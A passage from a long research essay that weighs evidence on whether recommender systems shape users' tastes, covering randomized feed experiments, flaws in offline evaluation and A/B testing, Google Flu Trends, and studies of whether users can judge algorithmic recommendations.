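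Two sets of Music Lab data scored 11 and 15 per cent. Sinha and colleagues describe the first as having no download counts, but the two sets together contain as many people as the whole 2006 experiment. The first is therefore probably the version that showed most participants the counts without ranking the songs by them. If so, both sets involve influence, which is weaker in the first.

The scores are more useful for comparing collections than for estimating how much the recommender caused. Sinha and colleagues chose to set α to 1 throughout because it separates the ratings most clearly, rather than from a measurement of the feedback. The scores can't be checked against the true ratings, which they call "a convenient fiction", because no real collection includes them. The formula also shrinks patterns that are strong simply because many people share a taste.

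The last three assumptions also limit how much the recommender can have influenced choices. Sinha and colleagues explain that its effects must be secondary to some other, true effect, or cover only a short time. The method therefore can't test Lanier's claim that recommendations have come to dominate the data, because its assumptions rule that out.

### Turning a feed's ranking off

The most direct test is to change the ranking for randomly chosen users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, did this on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. For a month, two million people got randomly picked posts instead of a personalised feed, while six million others kept the usual ranking. Those with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform and viewed 14 per cent fewer posts.

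Kalra focused on abusive political posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Random feeds reduced views of these posts by 27 per cent overall. Among people who had previously seen the most, those with the usual ranking saw 38 in the month, and those with random feeds saw about half as many. Among people who had previously seen the fewest, random feeds raised the number from 10 to 13. Personalisation had therefore made a large difference to what people saw.

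Random feeds made less difference to what people did and thought. People with random feeds shared 20 per cent fewer abusive posts in total, but when they saw one, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. In a survey afterwards, their political attitudes were close enough to the other group's to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. The most affected users said they spent more time on other apps.

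Kalra concludes that behaviour on the platform comes mainly from tastes people already had, based partly on an estimate that a 1 per cent cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16 per cent. But the model behind that estimate assumes that tastes are fixed, so the estimate can't be evidence that they are. The survey is better evidence, although a month of random posts can only test whether attitudes change within about a month.

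### Turning it on

An experiment on X suggests why switching a ranking off can seem to do nothing. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group that switched and similar users who didn't.

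| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Group size can't explain this difference, because about three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

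Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Someone who follows an account still sees its posts after returning to the chronological feed. To test this, the researchers looked at what the chronological feed would have contained for people who had switched the algorithm on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

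A switch-off test cannot detect this kind of lasting effect. Suppose an algorithm has raised the share of users who follow some activist from 8 to 12 per cent. If a researcher then switches it off for a random half of all users and nobody unfollows the activist, both halves stay at 12 per cent. The measured effect is zero, although the algorithm accounts for a third of the activist's followers. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

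The asymmetry could also arise because people who had switched from the default algorithmic feed to the chronological one react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

### Why some effects are large and others small

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. A ranking directly controls what people see, so the largest effects are on exposure and on which items people choose. Effects on opinions are smaller, and researchers haven't found any on political identity. In the University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, whereas deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

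Estimates of a recommender's influence also depend on what it is compared with. Without recommendations, Amazon shoppers could still find most things by searching. On a video feed, nearly everything people watch arrives through some kind of ranking, so the share of views that come through recommendations is a poor measure of the recommender's influence. Comparing it with another feed is more useful, but the result depends on which feed is used. Random posts drove Kalra's users away, while a chronological feed on X still showed posts from accounts people had chosen.

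Platforms also promote different things. In 2023, X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, while YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than its most partisan viewers. A finding about one platform is weak evidence about the other, and may stop being true after the platform's next update.

Other effects reach everyone, including the comparison group. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to see. Kalra's experiment couldn't detect this because it changed the feeds of only 1 per cent of the platform's users, so creators' incentives stayed the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation in which giving everyone a chronological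 feed made debate consistently less segregated, an effect that showed up only in the system as a whole.

### People who grew up inside the system

Lanier's argument is about people who have "grown up in the system", and none of these experiments has a comparison group of people who didn't. If earlier recommendations gave both groups in an experiment the same tastes, those tastes are counted as people's own.

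The Amazon estimate has the same limitation. It treats a visit as independent of the recommender if the shopper would have searched for the product anyway. But a shopper may search for a novelist because Amazon recommended her two years ago. The estimate counts that visit as a convenience click, even though it resulted from the earlier recommendation. Recommendations may cause at most a quarter of clicks in the short run, but the share that depends on the whole history of recommendations could be much larger, and the method cannot estimate it.

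The same small short-run effect can lead to very different long-run results. Suppose recommendations permanently replace 1 per cent of a person's remaining original tastes each month. After ten years, they will have replaced about 70 per cent. If they change tastes by the same amount each month but half of the accumulated change wears off before the next, the total never rises above about 2 per cent. A one-month experiment on new users would find a change of 1 per cent in both cases, and a survey that can only rule out differences of 5 points would probably not detect it.

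To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to assign people at random when they first join and follow them for years. They could, for example, permanently withhold recommendations from a small group. Even that group would hear about films from friends who use the recommender, and would choose among films that studios made for an audience that uses it.

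## Why can the operator's own tests miss the drift?

An operator deciding whether to launch a new ranking next month can't follow users for years first, so it relies on quicker measures: total engagement, offline evaluation (scoring a recommender on records of past behaviour) and A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare the results. All three use behaviour that the recommender has already influenced, so the results can look good while recommendations drift away from what people want.

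### Watch time can rise while the match gets worse

Suppose a feed shows someone 100 short videos. Half match her interests, and she watches each of those for 30 seconds. She watches the others for 10 seconds each, for a total of 2,000 seconds. A new ranking shows only 40 videos that match her interests and fills the other 60 places with videos that build up to a surprise, which she watches for 20 seconds each. Her total watch time rises by 20 per cent, to 2,400 seconds, even though the feed shows her 20 per cent fewer videos that match her interests.

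The operator can notice this only by asking her. In January 2026, Meta described doing so on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It explained that models trained only on signals such as likes and watch time tend to recommend videos that have high short-term value but miss people's true interests. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. It used the answers to check its existing rules of thumb for inferring interests and to train a new model.

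| Measure | Old heuristics | Model trained on survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos labelled a match, the share that users agreed were one | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos that users called a match, the share labelled as one | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all videos labelled correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that users considered about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos a match. Out of 1,000 videos, the heuristics would have labelled about 370 as matches, and roughly 180 of those labels would have been correct. Their precision was therefore only about nine points better than picking videos at random. Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics were.

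Meta's precision rose from 48.3 per cent to 63.2 per cent, but these figures aren't the share of recommendations that suited people. Social Media Today reported that "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3 per cent to more than 70, which compares the old precision with the new accuracy.

Meta then added the new model's predictions to the ranking and tested the result on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. So recommendations can match what people want better without reducing engagement. But the earlier engagement totals hadn't shown that the old ranking could be improved in this way.

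The survey covered only videos that the system had already shown people. The recall of 66.1 per cent therefore applies only to suitable videos among those shown, not to suitable videos elsewhere in the catalogue. Meta weighted the answers to make up for people who didn't respond, but weighting cannot supply opinions about videos that nobody saw. The answers also reflect people's current interests, including any that earlier recommendations created.

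In *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta team asked people about randomly chosen recommended videos, including ones they had skipped. The team collected about 64,000 answers from 18 countries on how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Likes, shares and other engagement signals revealed little about these answers. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers about whether a video matched the person's interests made no significant difference.

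An operator who keeps only the survey questions that predict return visits would therefore drop the question about interests. The remaining question is closer to a forecast of engagement than a check on it, since people may expect to return to videos they don't think are worth their time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also trains a ranking on survey answers, which it describes as scarce but more direct than behaviour. How much these answers can correct the drift depends on which questions the operator asks.

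Averages can also mislead an operator who is deciding which kinds of video to promote. The Chinese video app Kuaishou ran an experiment that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the random videos with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34 per cent of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13 per cent when it had been picked at random.

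Some of that gap exists because the recommender did its job of matching videos with people who will like them. Some may come from prominence, which can't be ruled out because the data don't include each video's place in the list. Either way, a dashboard figure of 34 per cent for a category doesn't show how much viewers in general like it. An operator would have badly misjudged how much viewers liked the categories but got most of the ranking right, since seven of the ten categories that did best in the random data were also in the ordinary top ten.

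### Past records favour familiar recommendations

In a typical offline evaluation, an engineer hides some of each person's recorded choices, trains a recommender on the rest and checks how many of the hidden choices it predicts. This is inexpensive and puts no users at risk. But *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) points out that the records have no outcome for items the old recommender didn't show. The exception is items people found by themselves.

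Suppose 100 people use a film service. Given an equal choice, 40 would prefer a crime film and 60 a documentary. The old recommender puts the crime film on everyone's front page. All 40 who prefer it watch it, and so do 10 of the others. Another 10 find the documentary by searching, and the remaining 40 watch neither. The log holds 50 viewings of the crime film and 10 of the documentary.

An engineer uses these 60 viewings to test three new recommenders:

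- The first recommends the crime film to everyone, as the old one did. It guesses 50 of the 60 viewings correctly, or 83 per cent.
- The second recommends the documentary to everyone. It guesses 10 correctly, or 17 per cent, although more people would prefer its choice.
- The third knows everyone's true preference. It correctly guesses the 40 crime fans and the 10 people who searched for the documentary, but it gets the 10 who settled for the crime film wrong. It also scores 83 per cent.

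The test can't distinguish a perfect recommender from a copy of the old one. If one more documentary lover had settled for the crime film, the copy would have scored higher. The 40 people who watched neither film would gain most from the perfect recommender, but they aren't in the test.

Chaney and colleagues, whose simulation showed users' behaviour becoming more alike, point out that tests on records collected under one recommender favour new recommenders that resemble it. An operator who uses these tests to choose each new recommender may keep choosing ones similar to the last.

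In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) compared such tests with much more complete data on what people like, to find out how far the tests can be trusted. One dataset, from Kuaishou, covered 1,411 people who had watched almost all of 3,327 videos. In the other, 51 MovieLens users said how much they wanted to see films that several different algorithms had suggested. For each dataset, Parajuli and colleagues trained about 100 versions of various recommenders and ranked them twice, first by an ordinary offline test and then by the fuller data.

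Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For lists of ten films that people very much wanted to see, the best test design on MovieLens reached only 0.29, which means it put about 65 per cent of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50. The recommender that ranked first on the fuller data came 40th in that test.

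On Kuaishou, τ was negative for every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the offline test put about four out of five pairs of recommenders in the wrong order, so an operator would have done better to pick from the bottom of the list than from the top.

This doesn't prove that resemblance to the old system caused the errors. Some of the algorithms treat the share of a video someone watched as if it were a rating, and they did particularly badly in the ordinary test. The Kuaishou test also ignored the order in which people watched the videos. On MovieLens, the fuller data covered only films that some algorithm had suggested, which may have made the two rankings agree more than they should. Parajuli and colleagues didn't separate these causes. But the results show that a recommender can rank first in an offline test without being the best match for people's interests.

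Even an accurate offline test measures a recommender at a single moment. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated repeated retraining and, like earlier simulations, found that some algorithms increasingly favoured popular items, which a test before launch would have missed. Their simulated users chose at random from a list of 30 items and gave about four stars to whatever they picked, so the recommender never received low ratings that might have corrected it. When they adjusted the lists to favour less popular items, however, the benefits could last through many rounds of retraining.

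### When two versions share what they learn

A/B tests avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because the new version shows its own choices to real people. But they measure only the difference between two versions. If both versions narrow people's tastes at the same rate, the test will show no difference, even if that rate is high.

Another problem is that both versions usually train on data from all users. In the earlier example, film A has a true click rate of 10 per cent and film B has one of 12 per cent, but an early accident left B's estimate at 5 per cent. The old version always shows the film with the higher estimate. The new version does this nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the two at random.

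If everyone had the old version, it would keep showing A and get clicks 10 per cent of the time. If everyone had the new version, it would learn that B is better and show B 95 per cent of the time, for a click rate of 11.9 per cent, which is 1.9 percentage points higher.

When both versions in an A/B test learn from pooled data, the new version's experiments also correct the old version's estimate of B. The old version then switches to B and gets 12 per cent. The new version gets 11.9 per cent because it still sometimes shows A. The old version therefore wins the test because it used data from the new version's experiments.

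Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. Their mathematical model includes a simple case in which half the users get each version and any given data would help both versions equally. Let W be how much the recommendations for a typical user depend on other users' data. Let γ0 and γ1 be how useful the data from the old and new versions are. The test's error is then approximately:

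bias = W(γ0 − γ1)

If the new version produces better data, γ1 is larger and the bias is negative, so the test underestimates the new version. The test misses the whole benefit of the better data because both versions share it during the test.

Brennan and colleagues examine three designs that keep the data more separate. The table shows how much of the gain each design would miss in this simple case if the new version's better data raised engagement by 2 percentage points.

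| Design | How it works | Drawback | Points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Both versions train on everyone's data | Each version benefits from the other's data | 2 |
| Data-diverted | Each version trains only on its own users' data | Both have less data, which may hurt one more than the other | 1 |
| Cluster-randomised | Everyone in a group of similar users gets the same version | Some influence still crosses between groups, and the results are less precise | 0.4, if a fifth of the influence crosses |
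| User-corpus co-diverted | Each version has its own users and its own half of the items | Both have less data and fewer items to recommend | 1, plus half of any extra benefit the new version would get from a full catalogue |

In this case, grouping users works better than separating the data if less than half of the influence crosses between groups. But the ranking of the designs depends on the algorithms. Brennan and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, in which all three designs reduced the bias. Splitting both users and items generally worked best, and grouping users worst. In the most severe cases, an ordinary test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users would accept a version's recommendations.

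They then looked for the effect in an experiment on a large commercial recommender. The experiment randomly assigned a quarter of countries to a version that promoted recently published items. If data from those countries influenced recommendations elsewhere, engagement with recent items should also have risen in the other countries, especially those with similar viewing habits. The more similar a country on the old version was to the countries on the new one, the more its engagement with recent items rose. There was almost no such relationship among the countries on the new version.

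The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment assigned the new version at random but didn't randomize how much each country's habits overlapped with other countries'. Countries with similar tastes might have turned to the same new videos for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. Still, their explanation predicts this pattern, and the pattern suggests that the old version's results had changed although its program hadn't.

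### When the test picks the wrong winner

An operator can often accept a biased estimate if it still shows which version is better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) find that whether it does depends on why the worse version is worse.

The test still gives the right answer when a version experiments too much, because constantly showing random films wastes viewers' time whether or not the versions share data. When a version experiments too little, sharing data hides this weakness, because the version learns from the other's experiments without using its own viewers' time on them. It then comes out ahead in the test, as in the film example.

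Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best item. On its own, a version that never experiments can get stuck on the wrong item, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a version that experiments sensibly, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive. The experimenting version's regret keeps growing because of its experiments, though with the standard amount of experimentation it grows very slowly, in line with the logarithm of the number of users. The test therefore shows a small lead for the version that never experiments, although that version would do far worse by itself, and running the test longer doesn't correct the mistake.

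These proofs assume a fixed set of items with fixed appeal and users who all have the same tastes. In the film example, the old version would keep its corrected estimate of B after the test, so choosing that version would do no immediate harm. The harm would come when new films arrived and no version was experimenting any more, which could happen quickly on a service that adds videos every day.

Operators often launch a new version gradually, giving it a larger share of users at each stage. If the new version is better, the average result for all users should improve as its share grows. Li and colleagues suggest treating a drop in that average as a warning sign. The new version may have seemed better because it depended on the other version's experiments, which become rarer as that version loses users. The check needs no separate data, but a holiday or a change in the news could also lower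 the average and cause a false alarm.

A/B tests can also miss effects that appear only when most of the platform changes. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new format for thumbnails (the small preview pictures in a feed) on the gaming platform Roblox, where they work. Roblox introduced the format in two phases. Each time, the A/B test before launch showed no clear effect, but analyses after launch showed an improvement. Zheng and Zhao think creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and content that did well in it then got more exposure. They give no figures and don't explain how they measured the improvement, so other changes on the platform could have contributed.

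They argue that this kind of error usually favours the version already in use, because most users, creators and training data have adapted to it. In their example, the test missed a benefit, but it could miss harm in the same way. As in Kalra's experiment, creators have little reason to respond to a ranking that few users see. If the new ranking rewards misleading thumbnails, the damage would appear after launch, when the operator no longer has a comparison group.

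### Google's flu estimates

Google Flu Trends, though not a recommender, shows how a company's suggestions can distort its own measurements. It used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In early 2013, the press reported that its estimate was more than double the figure it was supposed to predict, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article by David Lazer and colleagues, found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

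Part of the problem was in the original model. Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some were bound to match by chance. They had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which peak in winter as flu does. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which struck outside the usual season. Lazer and colleagues describe that version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google revised the model later that year.

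They suspected a different cause for the long run of high estimates after 2011. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might type "cough", see flu among the possibilities and search for flu treatments. The model always treated a given level of searching as the same amount of illness, so it would have counted these searches as more flu.

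Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold did rise and fall with the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 search terms it used, so Lazer and colleagues couldn't confirm the explanation. Alarming news reports probably also encouraged people to search, although they could hardly account for two years of overestimates.

*Twitter: Big Data Opportunities* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a later reply to other researchers, stressed that such problems are not inherent in research with large data sets. The evidence on recommenders supports this. Employees of Meta, Google and Roblox helped to find and publish the faults in their own companies' methods by asking users questions, comparing countries and checking again after launch. This counts against Lanier's claim that there is "no way to know" what a recommender is doing, at least for operators willing to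 look beyond their usual tests.

The flu estimates were easier to check than recommendations are, because the CDC's reports came from doctors and didn't depend on what people typed into Google. Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's model did. Combining the model with older CDC data cut its average error by about half, so the searches were useful once independent data corrected them. Meta's survey is less independent than the CDC's reports, because Meta can only ask people about videos its own system has shown them.

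## Can users tell whether recommendations reflect anything real?

The users in Meta's survey didn't consider most of the videos a match for their interests, so people don't approve of whatever a system shows them. But a recommender is harder to judge than a video, because a viewer can know that she enjoyed a video without knowing whether the service chose it for her, showed it to everyone or picked it at random.

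Loss of judgement, in Lanier's sense, therefore depends on whether people know that a system is choosing for them and whether they can tell a well-matched choice from an arbitrary one. Someone could remain just as good at choosing for herself and still not know whether a recommendation had anything to do with her.

### Knowing that a system is choosing

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users about News Feed, which showed a selection of posts by their friends and the pages they followed. Each participant said whether a public story shared by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five didn't know that Facebook left any posts out. If they missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled past it too quickly or hadn't visited often enough.

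Some participants had drawn false conclusions about their friends. Seven thought that people whose posts Facebook had hidden didn't post, and a few thought a friend had left the site. The participant quoted in the study's title had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that they weren't close.

Long exposure to the feed didn't seem to teach people that it was filtered. Those who knew about the filtering hadn't been members noticeably longer than those who didn't, and Facebook hadn't hidden a noticeably larger share of their friends' posts. But they visited the site more often, about 27 times a day on average compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had tried to adjust their feeds. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively to discover the algorithm without outside help. Awareness could also lead to engagement, since people who know about a filter have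 more reason to adjust it.

The participants came from around Champaign, Illinois, and roughly matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. Still, a sample of 40 people from 2015 is a poor guide to how many users today are unaware that an algorithm selects what they see. By 2023, for instance, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one.

Knowing that a filter exists is different from knowing how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a 2016 interview study of 40 Facebook users, recorded ten "folk theories" of how the site chose what to show them.

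### What a user has to compare with

Eslami and colleagues also built FeedVis, a tool that showed everything a participant's friends had posted in up to a week beside the posts that News Feed had shown. Participants could then say what they would change. On average, they moved 43 per cent of the friends they reviewed to a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown". They were more satisfied with the choice of posts, and moved only three or four when given ten shown posts and ten hidden ones. Many had been angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering.

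People usually can't see what a recommender left out, which makes it hard to check whether its recommendations reflect their taste. Suppose a viewer would like 30 per cent of the films in a service's large catalogue and love 5 per cent. If the service picks 20 films at random, she'll like about six of them, and there is a 64 per cent chance that she'll love at least one. She could reasonably conclude that the service understands her taste, because she doesn't know how many films she'd like on a random list.

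Even seeing one random list might not help her much. If the service improved its picks so that she liked 40 per cent of them, about three times in ten a random list of 20 would still contain at least as many films she liked as the service's list. The missing baseline in Lanier's argument would therefore be a problem even for a careful, sceptical viewer.

### A mood meter that moved at random

Researchers can test people's judgement by showing them output that the researchers know is arbitrary. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), 12 people wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the screen moved as they typed, and the researchers told them that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random after each longer word, with a slight drift in one direction.

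Participants rated the program's accuracy from 1 to 7, and the median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate". Many had tested it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times and worked out a reason for each. Another added some positive words to a gloomy paragraph and was impressed that the gauge barely responded. A third thought they hadn't given the program enough input. Three participants wrote as if the gauge might have detected real feelings that their text didn't express.

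These explanations show how a test can fail to expose a random system. If users think a gauge is perceptive when it responds and even more perceptive when it doesn't, they won't count anything it does as evidence against it.

The study is a small pilot, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge, and they changed the system between the first four participants. They didn't include a working meter, so the study can't show whether people would have rated a real one higher. The drift may also have made the random meter right by accident. If someone had a mostly good week and the meter drifted upwards, "slightly accurate" was a fair description of the overall result.

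Springer and colleagues also describe earlier work on KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Its output wasn't random, but users hesitated to correct it even when they disagreed. One said, "that's who the system says I am".

People can test a video recommendation by watching the video and seeing whether it bores them, but they have few ways to test a personality description or a mood reading. Both in Kalra's experiment and on Kuaishou, people watched less when random videos replaced recommended ones. These results don't show whether viewers realised why the videos had become less interesting, or whether they would have noticed a smaller decline in quality.

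### Search results in reverse

Search engines also rank items, and searchers can often clearly recognise success. Someone looking for the home page of a statistician called Michael Jordan will usually know when they have found it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used this as one of ten tasks in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They tracked students' eyes during Google searches and secretly reversed the order of the results for some students, so that Google's top result appeared at the bottom of the page, usually in tenth place.

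When asked afterwards, none of the participants said they had suspected manipulation. But those who saw reversed results read more of the descriptions on the page and clicked lower down, at an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 for those who saw the normal order. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80.

If the reversed group had picked the same results as the normal group, the average position of their picks on a page of ten would have been about 8.3. Their actual average was only about a quarter of the way from the normal group's average to 8.3, so their behaviour changed in the right direction but far too little to undo the reversal. These figures are rough because the reversed group had only five people.

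*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by the same team, found that participants strongly favoured links near the top even when the descriptions were less relevant. They examined the degraded results more carefully but were less successful at the tasks. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) likewise found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low in the list.

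A German replication in 2016 was more encouraging. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, gave 25 students normal, slightly altered or reversed results. Students with reversed results spent 38 seconds on a results page, compared with 17 for those with the normal order. Google's top result got about 80 per cent of first clicks in its usual place and about half when it was at the bottom of the page. Position strongly affected where students looked, but relevance better predicted what they clicked.

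Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching, or that their participants, most of whom studied library science or related subjects, were unusually skilled. The procedure may also have contributed, because participants rated the relevance of all ten results after every task, which could have taught them to read the next page more carefully. The 2005 study used separate judges for the ratings.

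Both experiments suggest that people can sense when a list is poor and work harder, even if they don't know what is wrong with it. A feed gives them fewer clues than a search does. People who open a video app to pass the time aren't looking for a particular video, so they have no sign that a better one was further down.

### Sliders that do nothing

Some services let users adjust their recommendations, so users could try to find out what the system is doing by changing a setting and seeing what happens. But *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they expected from a setting, they often blamed themselves.

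One control, a slider labelled as adjusting the popularity of posts, actually put them in random order. It still raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, a large effect for a control that didn't work as labelled.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 people from a representative panel of US households. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a fake slider that showed a random seventh of the posts at each position, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no setting, and some of them saw a randomly ordered feed.

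The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, roughly an eighth of the original effect. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Among those who did, the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. The working slider seemed to do no better. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect.

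So the retest gives little reason to think that fake controls make people much happier. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) also urge caution about such effects, because they found that having a choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it does improve their chances.

Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason the earlier result was so much larger. The original feed displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave people more to read. In the retest, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, some of the original satisfaction came from a real benefit that people credited to the wrong cause.

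But the retest suggests that people find it hard to tell a working control from a fake one. A minute isn't long to work out what a slider does, and people browsing for entertainment may not care. A typical setting on a real platform is even harder to check, because the effect of "see less like this" may appear days later, mixed in with other changes to the feed.

### Training a feed on purpose

Many users try to manage their recommendations. Thirty Facebook users answered a follow-up message from Eslami and colleagues two to six months after being interviewed, and 21 of them had begun trying to influence what they saw. Several switched to the "Most Recent" setting. Some liked a friend's posts to keep that friend in their feed, while others liked fewer posts because of how likes affected their feed. One participant, who had known about the algorithm all along, sometimes deliberately ignored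 people so that their posts would disappear.

These people knew the program was responding to them and tried to use it as a tool, so they don't fit Lanier's picture of users who make themselves dumb so that a program looks smart. Most were at least as satisfied with News Feed as before, but six were less satisfied, and one stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

When users deliberately train a recommender, their engagement becomes harder for the operator to interpret. A like may mean that someone enjoyed a post, or only that they want to keep seeing posts from the same person. An operator who treats every like as enjoyment will misread the likes given for the second reason, even though those users have expressed a real wish.

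Users can also misread the system. Eslami and colleagues mention people who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were actually prominent because they were popular with other users. Blocking the mothers would have removed the pictures and seemed to confirm that the mothers posted too many.

Platforms also provide buttons for rejecting recommendations. *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation report by Ricks and McCrosky (2022), tested how well such buttons work on YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the volunteers used a browser plug-in, and the test covered four controls: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Remove from watch history".

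TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that YouTube's controls reduced unwanted recommendations by almost half at best and had the opposite effect at worst. Mozilla calls the controls ineffective, which is fair for someone who pressed a button to stop a kind of video altogether, but a reduction of nearly half is still substantial.

A user would find it hard to tell whether a button for rejecting videos works. If she would otherwise have seen ten more videos of the kind she rejected, and the button cuts this to six, she sees six videos she asked not to see. She doesn't see that four others were removed, so she may decide that the button does nothing. A useless button can also seem to work if the videos were about to go out of fashion anyway. To measure the button's effect, someone has to compare people who pressed it with similar people who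 didn't.

How well the buttons work also varies between platforms and over time. Signalling a lack of interest worked much better in the 2026 TikTok test than YouTube's controls did in 2022, although the TikTok test used bots with one simple interest, which is easier to match than a person's interests.

Some people avoid the official controls altogether. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing settings made little difference to how satisfied people were with their feeds. They also found that people often improvised, for instance by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want, which at least has an effect they can see.

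### Choosing without help

People who follow poor recommendations may still be able to choose well when they try, so following them does not mean that people have become worse at choosing.

Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, report five experiments in which consumers followed an algorithm's recommendations even when these were inferior. They attribute this to consumers' belief that algorithms have more expertise about the products than they do. That belief is often reasonable, since a person who has found a recommender reliable can save effort by trusting it, even if this occasionally leads to a bad choice. The experiments are evidence that people sometimes rely on recommenders too much, but they don't test whether relying on one makes people choose less well later.

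In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo offer a theory of how that could happen. They assume that people are partly unsure of their own tastes and learn about them by trying things. A recommender affects what people try, and therefore what they learn.

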